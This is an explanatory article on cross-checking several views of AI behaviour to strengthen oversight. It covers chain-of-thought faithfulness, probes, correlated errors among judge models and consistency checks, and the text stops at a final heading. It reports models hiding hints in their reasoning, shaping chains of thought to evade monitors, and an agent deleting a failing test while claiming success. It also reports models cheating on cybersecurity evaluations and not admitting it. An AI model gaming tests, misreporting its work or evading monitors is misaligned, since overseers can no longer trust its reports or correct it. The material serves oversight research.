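# Using multiple representations of model behaviour to cross-check interpretability and oversight

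## What a view of a model is, and what readable text leaves out

People oversee an AI model mostly by reading its answers, the reasoning it wrote before answering, or short English labels that researchers have attached to parts of its internal computation. Each of these is a *view*, meaning any representation of what a model does that an overseer can inspect. The log of an agent's actions and the raw numbers inside the model are also views. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program until its tests pass. The agent deletes the failing test and reports "all tests now pass". An overseer who reads only this message would miss the deletion, which appears in the log of the agent's file changes.

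Cross-checking views means comparing two or more of them for the same behaviour to see whether they are consistent. The idea has no founding paper or agreed name, and the relevant evidence is scattered among people who study whether models' explanations are true, put test questions into other languages, examine networks' internals, or audit models before release. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes close to the idea when it defines *monitorability* as the degree to which one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". That definition doesn't favour text, but text gets most of the attention because anyone can read it.

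### From text to numbers and back

A language model computes with numbers, so a program first cuts the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 100,000. "The capital of France is" is about five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a list of several thousand numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer updates every list by mixing in information from earlier positions in the text, a step called attention, and by transforming each list on its own. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position, for example the 4,096 numbers at layer 20 for the token "France".

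At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the activation h over the last token by a large matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts these scores, z = Wh, into probabilities by giving token i the probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The program picks a token, most likely "Paris", adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the whole answer one token at a time.

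So does a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its answers and actions. An example is "17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4, so 340 + 68". Writing out intermediate results helps because the model has a fixed number of layers, so each token gets the same number of sequential computing steps. A problem that needs more steps has to be spread over several tokens.

The text a model writes captures only a small part of its computation. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while an activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 65,000 bits. Much of that capacity may hold nothing of interest, so the ratio doesn't measure concealed thought. But because attention lets later positions draw directly on earlier activations, the model can still use intermediate work that never appeared in the text.

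### Terms for reading activations

People can't read raw activations directly, so researchers have built several tools for interpreting them. These tools all treat the numbers in an activation as coordinates. A *basis* is the set of directions those coordinates are measured along, and changing it changes the coordinates but not the activation. For example, a toy activation with coordinates (3, 1) has coordinates of about 2.83 and 1.41 when both axes are turned by 45 degrees (the sign of the smaller one depends on which way its axis points).

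A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. They might collect activations from sentences they know to be true or false and fit a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the final matrix W to an activation from an intermediate layer, which gives a ranking over output tokens. If "Paris" ranks first at layer 20 of 40, W can already decode that answer from the activation halfway through the model.

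A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions out of a large learned set. It approximates an activation h as h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, the d's are the learned directions and nearly all of the a's are zero. It might typically use 50 directions out of 65,000 for one activation. Each direction is called a *feature* and usually has a short English label, such as "legal contracts", which a person or another model wrote after looking at texts that activate it. The directions form a basis only in a loose sense, since there are many more of them than the activation has dimensions and they rebuild it inexactly.

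The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) measures how closely rebuilt activations match the originals. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the rebuilt activations' total squared error to the original activations' total squared distance from their average. With an error of 50 and a distance of 200, the FVE is 0.75. Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The FVE also applies to a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text (perhaps "a question about European capitals") and the other rebuilds the activation from that text.

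An instrument that produces English explanations can make false claims. A *confabulation* is a fluent claim in an explanation that the evidence does not support, such as a mention of a court case in the description of an activation that came from a recipe. One way to check for confabulations is *intervention*, which means deliberately changing an internal state and observing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if a feature is labelled "writing in French", an experimenter can switch it off while the model is writing in French. If the model keeps writing in French as before, the label is wrong or at least incomplete.

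### Three ways to get a second view

An overseer who wants a second view of a model can change the *encoding*, the form in which content is written, such as its language, script, wording or file format. "Twelve" and "12" are two encodings of one number. Asking a model the same question in English and in Swahili gives two answers to compare. But each answer comes from a separate run, so changing the encoding may change the model's behaviour as well as the overseer's picture of it.

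Changing the basis avoids this because the researcher works on one activation from one run, so anything that looks different comes from the new coordinates.

The remaining option is to look at another channel of the same run, which could be the text, the activations or the actions. The coding agent's message and its file log are two channels, and a probe on its activations would supply another. These channels record different points in the episode, and nothing guarantees that each contains everything the others do. A chain of thought can omit something without contradicting it, and most problems with reading a model's text are omissions of this kind.

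### What written reasoning omits

Safety researchers have placed much hope in the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has authors from most of the large AI laboratories, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. The fragility has to do with *faithfulness*, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as how far the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model uses. Those mechanisms are hard to read directly, so researchers usually detect unfaithfulness through inconsistent behaviour. For instance, a model may give the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and argue for it differently each time. The same paper looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planting anything in the prompts. It found that reasoning models, which developers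 train to write long chains of thought, were more faithful than other models but not entirely faithful.

In April 2025, Anthropic published a more controlled test. Its researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and put hints about the answer in the prompts. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were ones an overseer would want to know about, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. Some hints pointed to the right option and others deliberately pointed to a wrong one. The researchers checked that a model had used the hint, for example by seeing whether its answer switched to the hinted option, and then looked for any mention of the hint in its chain of thought.

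Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more worrying class of hints, which included the unauthorized access, the rate was higher for Claude, at 41%, and lower for R1, at 19%. The chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained Claude on harder mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its reasoning would disclose more. Disclosure rose at first and then levelled off, at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

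Both models are now several generations old, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Anthropic also listed several limits of the design, and the most relevant here is that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. On a harder problem, a model might be unable to reach the answer without writing down what it relied on. That is the best argument for trusting written reasoning, but it would weaken if models gained enough control over their text to leave out the revealing parts, or became able to do the hard part without writing, as they might. Researchers measured both abilities in 2026.

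OpenAI's researchers call a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought *controllability*. Their test suite, CoT-Control, contains over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that comply. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% across 13 models. The models, listed in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, include some from Anthropic and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI. Their reasoning often included a note that they were breaking the instruction, yet they kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning (training by reward)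 lowered the scores. OpenAI considered the results good news, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

They soon rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are not exactly comparable with the March range, because they cover only the question-answering part of the suite and are limited to chains of similar length, since longer chains are harder to control. The comparison among the three models is fair, though, and the rise is very large. Astra's controllability also increased over the course of reinforcement learning, contrary to the earlier pattern, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause. In one published example, Astra was told to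 think about anything other than the question, and it wrote a few lines about a sunlit desk and gave the right answer.

Following an instruction about style is different from hiding a plan unprompted. The Russian business outlet Инк, reporting on a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, relays the researchers' caution that control over the text does not prove intent to deceive, and that in some trials the models with more control were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra nevertheless concludes that the results underline the need for auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

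The other weak point is work that a model does without writing anything down. AISI has tracked this in its tests of models before release. Its report of 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The best-known figure comes from a press article, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), by the technology desk of a Chinese news site. It reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty in human time, not of the time the model took.

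OpenAI's system card also reports that Astra can do a much larger set of tasks with its reasoning switched off, including tasks that demand an immediate numeric answer and so leave no room to work things out elsewhere in the output. Citing AISI, it puts the growth at perhaps an order of magnitude, a rougher estimate than the press figures but consistent with them (40 over 6 is about seven). If these estimates are about right, fewer problems are now hard enough to force a model to show its working. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, Astra should still have to do some of that reasoning in its chain of thought.

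*Lie to Me* (2026), in its review of earlier work, separates monitorability from faithfulness because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits a key factor. AISI tested models on cybersecurity tasks for cheating, which it defines as reaching the goal through a shortcut the task does not permit, and reported that every model it tested for this attempted it. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the tests covered five models with 475 runs each. When the testers asked afterwards, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. The chains of thought did not make up for this, since some models had written almost nothing at the step where they cheated. Both the answers to direct questions and the written reasoning therefore left out conduct that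 was visible in the models' actions.

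## What agreement and disagreement between views can show

A second view of a model's behaviour may only make information easier to read, or it may supply information that the first view lacks. Translating models' answers into another language, for example, could not have revealed the cheating that models left out of those answers in AISI's tests. What an overseer can conclude when two views agree depends on whether the second view adds information, and on whether the two views tend to be wrong together.

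### Information that a limited reader can use

The coding agent that deleted a failing test could also have written "all tests now pass" after an honest repair, so a reader can't tell from the message which happened, whether it is in English, French or Base64 (a format that rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols). The *data processing inequality*, a theorem in Claude Shannon's information theory, generalizes this. The *mutual information* between a view X and a fact Y is the average drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from seeing X. A view computed from X alone can't have more mutual information with Y than X has. A reversible re-encoding of X has exactly as much, because a reader could recover X from it.

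Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and real readers are limited. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a reader. They represent the reader by a set V of prediction rules, such as all linear classifiers. Each rule f looks at x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible value y of the fact. The reader's remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y|X), is the average of −log f[x](y) at the true value under the best rule in V. Usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers that uncertainty:

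I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose half of a model's messages contain instructions for picking a lock, and a monitor that can read only plain English must identify them. Before reading a message, the monitor has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. When the messages are in English, the monitor is right 90% of the time and gives each answer a probability of 90%. That leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the usable information is about 0.53 bits per message. When the same messages are in Base64, the monitor can only guess, and the usable information is zero. Decoding the messages restores the 0.53 bits, although it adds no information in Shannon's sense. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted text and conclude that computation can create usable information.

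The choice of re-encoding matters a great deal. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a code that replaces every distinct sentence with its own integer. The code loses no information, but hardly any reader could use it. Finding a helpful re-encoding can also be infeasible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks random to any realistic reader who lacks the secret key, even if an orderly process produced it.

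The benefit of changing an activation's basis depends on the reader in the same way. Suppose a fact depends on whether the first coordinate is larger than the second. A person who inspects one coordinate at a time will miss it, but after a 45-degree rotation they can read it from the sign of a single coordinate. A linear probe gains nothing from the rotation, because it uses all the coordinates at once and can include the rotation in its weights.

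*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition from probabilities to any measure of success, such as accuracy on a task, and uses it to compare two readers. In the paper's example, a French text has no usable information for readers who understand only English. If a passage helps a reader who knows a secret code more than it helps an equally capable reader who doesn't, the difference between the two gains measures how much hidden information the passage contains.

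For cross-checking, the most useful quantity is how much information a second view adds to the first. Comparing the two views' scores does not measure this. For example, a representation that records the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", would predict parts of speech worse than the words themselves do, yet it would supply exactly the information the words lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the first view alone and another on both views together, then subtract the first probe's performance from the second's. Measured the usual way, the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, had 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech beyond what the words gave, and the second layer had 0.16. With the new method the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was information that a probe could get from the words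 anyway. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information also depends on direction, since a probe may be able to predict one view from another but not the reverse.

A separate channel can exceed the limit set by the data processing inequality because it isn't a function of the first view. The coding agent's file log is the clearest example. But a separate channel doesn't always add information. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), simple probes identified high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, while using much less compute. Given one high-stakes and one ordinary conversation, the probes ranked the high-stakes one higher more than 91% of the time on average. The paper leaves open whether any dangerous states show up only in activations.

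### A worked example with two views

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases. An overseer has two views of each case, and each view catches 80% of the misbehaviour and raises a false alarm in 5% of innocent cases. When one view raises a flag, and the overseer hasn't looked at the other, the probability of misbehaviour is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

The figure is low because innocent cases are so common that even a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more flags than the misbehaviour does.

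Now suppose the overseer looks at both views, and the two views' errors are independent. Among innocent cases, a false alarm in one view then doesn't make a false alarm in the other more likely, and the same holds for misses among misbehaving cases. In 10,000 cases, 100 of which involve misbehaviour, the overseer would see roughly the following.

| Result | Misbehaving cases | Innocent cases | Probability of misbehaviour |
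|---|---|---|---|
| Both views flag | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Only one view flags | 32 | 940 | 3% |
| Neither view flags | 4 | 8,935 | 0.04% |

A second flag raises the probability of misbehaviour from 14% to 72%. When only one view flags a case, the probability is about 3%, so a disagreement is usually a false alarm. This probability is still three times the base rate, so these cases may be worth a closer look if checking them takes little effort.

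The result depends heavily on the two views being independent. Suppose the second view repeats half of the first view's false alarms, perhaps because both react to the word "password" in harmless text. Each view alone is as accurate as before, but the number of innocent cases flagged by both rises from 25 to about 248. Only 64 of the 312 cases flagged by both, or about 21%, are then true positives. The second flag is much less informative, and the overseer could not have noticed this from the accuracy of either view.

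A second view adds little if it misses mostly the same misbehaviour as the first. If two views each miss 20% of misbehaviour and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second view repeats 80% of the first view's misses, together they miss 16%. This could easily happen when the same model wrote both views and left the same thing out of each.

An overseer can choose to act only when both views flag a case, which reduces false alarms, or when either one does, which reduces misses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the first policy helps when the monitors' false alarms are unrelated, and the second helps when their misses are unrelated. It illustrates this with two monitors, one built on sparse autoencoder features and the other a hand-written rule, applied to sentences that contain two names. Requiring both to flag removed all the false alarms.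 But the rule raised none by itself, so the combination could not have raised any, and the example doesn't really test the principle.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The largest measurements of shared errors compare different language models. They do not measure how strongly errors are correlated between views such as a chain of thought and a probe. They still matter for cross-checking because language models often interpret the views, for example by monitoring another model's reasoning, labelling its features or deciding whether two of its answers mean the same thing. If two such models share their mistakes, their verdicts may not be independent even when they read different views.

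Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared error, since accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly and err independently will both be right on 81% of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the agreement they observe and c_exp is the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy. It is 0 for independent models and positive for models that agree more than their accuracy explains. The calculation uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so models that prefer different wrong answers count as disagreeing. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in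 its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) uses a more direct measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, which had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but accurate models had similar errors even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

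Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Many questions have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the rest, so models can be expected to share wrong answers more often than they would by choosing at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This explanation shouldn't give an overseer much comfort, because two readers who make the same mistake provide little more evidence than one, whether the mistake comes from the question or from the readers.

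Several studies from 2026 convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this number is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). It equals k when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1, and it never exceeds 1/ρ, however large k is. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

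Kohli took a third of the sentences from those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But a different task, choosing the better of two responses, gave an effective number of 2.0. Shared difficulty, estimated from disagreement among the human annotators, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, depending on how finely the analysis divided the sentences. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the weighting methods had access to the correct answers.

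The models in Kohli's panel are no longer the most capable, and newer models seem to be more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences. Each model chose the preferred response 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies did not reduce the correlation, which was about the same for leading models from different companies (0.42) as for three Gemini models from Google (0.40).

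In the worked example, both views have a 5% false-alarm rate and the second repeats half of the first's false alarms, which gives a false-alarm correlation of 0.47. This is only loosely comparable to the figure of 0.56, which covers all errors on a different task. Still, the comparison suggests that the pessimistic version of the example, in which two flags give 21%, is plausible when two leading models do the reading.

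Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation between judges, but an extra judge is useful only if it is also reasonably accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones (which anyone can download). Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker judges make more mistakes, and a majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved by themselves.

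Copies of one model are at the other extreme. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), separate runs of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten copies trading in a simulated market got 67.6% of questions right, slightly fewer than a single copy (70.2%). An overseer who uses one model to read both the chain of thought and the action log may be close to this situation, although the two readings start from different material. Using different models is not always better in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between models. By the formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though the paper gives 1.3.

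Similar errors also bias models when they judge each other. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without a reference solution. The grades correlated with the similarity between the judge and the model it graded, at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models resemble a good judge more closely, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge after they controlled for accuracy. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that it causes higher grades, which would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

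### Finding the cause of a disagreement

In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions. So on about 14% of the questions, the vote was wrong although at least one model was right, but an overseer could use those correct answers only by working out which answer to believe.

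Suppose a program compares a model's answers in two languages and records that the model called two medicines safe to take together in English but unsafe in Swahili. The model may really behave differently in the two languages. The translation may have changed the question, for instance by using a word that covers a wider group of medicines. Or the two answers may mean the same thing, and the program may have misread one. A consistency check that only counts mismatches would treat all three cases the same way.

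When one of the views is internal, disagreement often comes from the tool used to read it. Researchers had noticed that probes trained to detect true statements sometimes contradict a model's answers and tend to be more accurate, and some took this to mean that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. In most of the disagreements, the probe or the answer was uncertain. Cases in which the answer was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were rare in two of the sets and common only in the third, where the probe also made many errors.

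The comparison was also uneven, because the probes had learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on labelled examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. Much of what looked like hidden knowledge may therefore have come from the probe's extra training. The two views still complemented each other in places. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, while a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. These models are small and old, and the same mixture of causes may not hold for current ones.

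Differences between internal views can also be arbitrary. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, points out that training rewards a model for its outputs, and many internal arrangements produce the same outputs. If one layer were reversibly scrambled and the next layer undid the scrambling, the model's behaviour would be unchanged, but the scrambled layer could become unintelligible. Some researchers reply that the design of networks encourages features to line up with particular axes, or that concepts correspond to directions in the activations. Srinivas agrees that these observations are important but considers it risky to rely on structure that nobody trained the model to have. If two models behave alike but a tool describes their internals differently, the difference may not affect what either model does.

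An overseer can separate the causes by changing one at a time. The overseer can start by running the identical question several times, because models choose their tokens partly at random and may give different answers on different runs. The next step is to test the reading tool, which needs no new run. The overseer applies another tool to the saved answers or activations, such as a human reader or a probe trained on different data, and tries both tools on cases with known answers. If the disagreement about the medicines disappears when a Swahili speaker reads the answers, the comparison program was at fault. If it remains, the overseer has a second translator write the question again and gives the new version to the same model. If the answer changes to match the English one, the first translation is the likely cause. A disagreement that remains after all these checks probably comes from the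 model.

When one of the views is internal, the overseer also needs to test whether the model uses the property that the view detects. Liu and colleagues note that a successful probe does not show this. Suppose the model answers "yes" and a probe on its activations indicates "no". The overseer can push the activation further along the probe's "no" direction and compare the effect with that of an equal-sized push in a random direction. If only the first push changes the answer to "no", the probe has found something that can affect the answer. If neither push has any effect, the probe may be detecting information that is in the activation but does not influence the answer, and the disagreement is then weak evidence that the model is concealing information.

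## Asking the same question in different wordings, languages and formats

Asking a model the same question in different wordings, languages or formats and comparing its answers can expose errors, even on questions that nobody can answer yet. This requires no access to the model's activations or written reasoning.

### Proving an error without an answer key

Such checks have a general form, which Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state with two relations. The relation P holds between questions, and a person must be able to verify it. The relation Q holds between answers. Under a consistency rule, if P holds between the questions x₁, …, xₙ, then Q must hold between their true answers y₁, …, yₙ:

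P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The overseer asks the model the questions and checks whether Q holds between its answers. If Q fails, at least one answer is wrong. Rewording is the simplest case, where P is "these questions mean the same" and Q is "these answers are the same". Other rules connect questions with different meanings. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The questions can also differ in format. An overseer could state a tax rule once in prose and once as a short program, and ask both times how much tax is due on the same income.

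Suppose a model forecasts a probability of 0.7 that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate conversation, a probability of 0.5 that it won't. The true probabilities must sum to 1, but these forecasts sum to 1.2, so their errors add up to at least 0.2 and at least one forecast is off by 0.1 or more. The sum doesn't show which one. If the true probability of passing is 0.7, only the second forecast is wrong, and if it is 0.5, only the first is.

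The proof works only if P holds. If a paraphrase turns "this year" into "within a year", two different answers may both be correct. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, accepting that they would find fewer errors. They checked machine-written paraphrases by hand but concede that they may have missed some faulty ones.

### Chess, forecasts and court decisions

Their first test was on chess, where programs play far better than people but some consistency rules are obvious to a beginner. The program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a board shouldn't change the rating if there are no pawns and no castling. Swapping the two sides' positions, playing the only legal move, or playing the move Leela ranks highest shouldn't change it either. Fluri and colleagues tested rotations and reflections on 200,000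 random boards and the other rules on 400,000 positions from a database of games.

Leela was consistent most of the time. Its ratings differed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of the rotated or reflected boards, 0.2% of the recommended moves, 0.05% of the forced moves and 0.01% of the swapped positions. Some of these failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after its own recommended move. Searching eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved boards to maximize the inconsistency found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs can be misleading.

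The forecasting test used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long since superseded. Its four checks used 175 questions paired with their negations, 104 questions with three paraphrases each, 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction (such as the 100-metre world record in successive years), and 51 sets of questions whose answers should obey Bayes' rule, P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A). The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. For a negation, the score is the distance between the sum of the two forecasts and 1, so the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.2, exactly at the threshold.

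| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-directional quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows are hard to compare with each other. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just over 0.04 already counts as a strong violation. Comparing the two models within a row is safer, and GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule than on the simpler checks. The researchers also asked the identical question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

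They also tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to write out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model can get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general.

The legal test had two parts. In the first, a small language model judged whether 500 cases contained a violation of human rights. Rewording a random fact in a case rarely changed the verdict. Rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily internally changed it far more often, flipping half of the "no violation" verdicts, though only 7% of the "violation" verdicts. In the second part, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then to ten versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal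 record. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail, but these decisions are still inconsistent, because a worse record shouldn't help a suspect get bail.

### Turning inconsistency into a guaranteed profit

Separate scales for each check make it hard to say how inconsistent a model is overall. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single measure based on betting. Suppose someone sells the forecaster a ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the bill passes, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

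Paleka and colleagues calculate the guaranteed profit in a market with logarithmic payoffs, which penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. If a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation, the profit is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

V is about 0.043 for forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5, and about 0.145 for forecasts of 0.99 and 0.21, which also sum to 1.2. A check fails when V reaches 0.01, roughly the profit from forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

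There are ten checks, including one for conditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B). OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites. The threshold is stricter than in the 2023 experiments, so these rates don't show that models had become worse.

More consistent forecasters were generally also more accurate. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Across forecasters, violations of the conditional check correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The negation check was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. All ten checks together gave 0.62 and 0.49 with the betting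 measure of inconsistency, and 0.85 and 0.66 with a statistical measure. These correlations are partly due to better models tending to do well at everything. The error rate on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined betting measure. The sample of forecasters was also small.

Correcting an inconsistency doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. The betting calculation turns 0.7 and 0.5 into about 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1. But if the bill passes, the correction has made the second forecast better and the first one worse. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects itself in this way. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues that numerical corrections of this kind risk making one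 forecast better by making another worse, and that a good correction needs the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast. A mismatch between two answers is therefore a reason to consult another view rather than average the two.

Training for accuracy may improve consistency more than training for consistency improves accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that models rewarded for accurate forecasts violated the checks less, even without training for consistency. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which computes the guaranteed profit from a whole set of related forecasts instead of testing a few selected rules, still found that inconsistency was common and often sizable. Inconsistency was higher for forecasts with rich logical relationships, even in models that did better on simpler ones. GPT-4's trouble with Bayes' rule fits this pattern.

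### The same referendum in four languages

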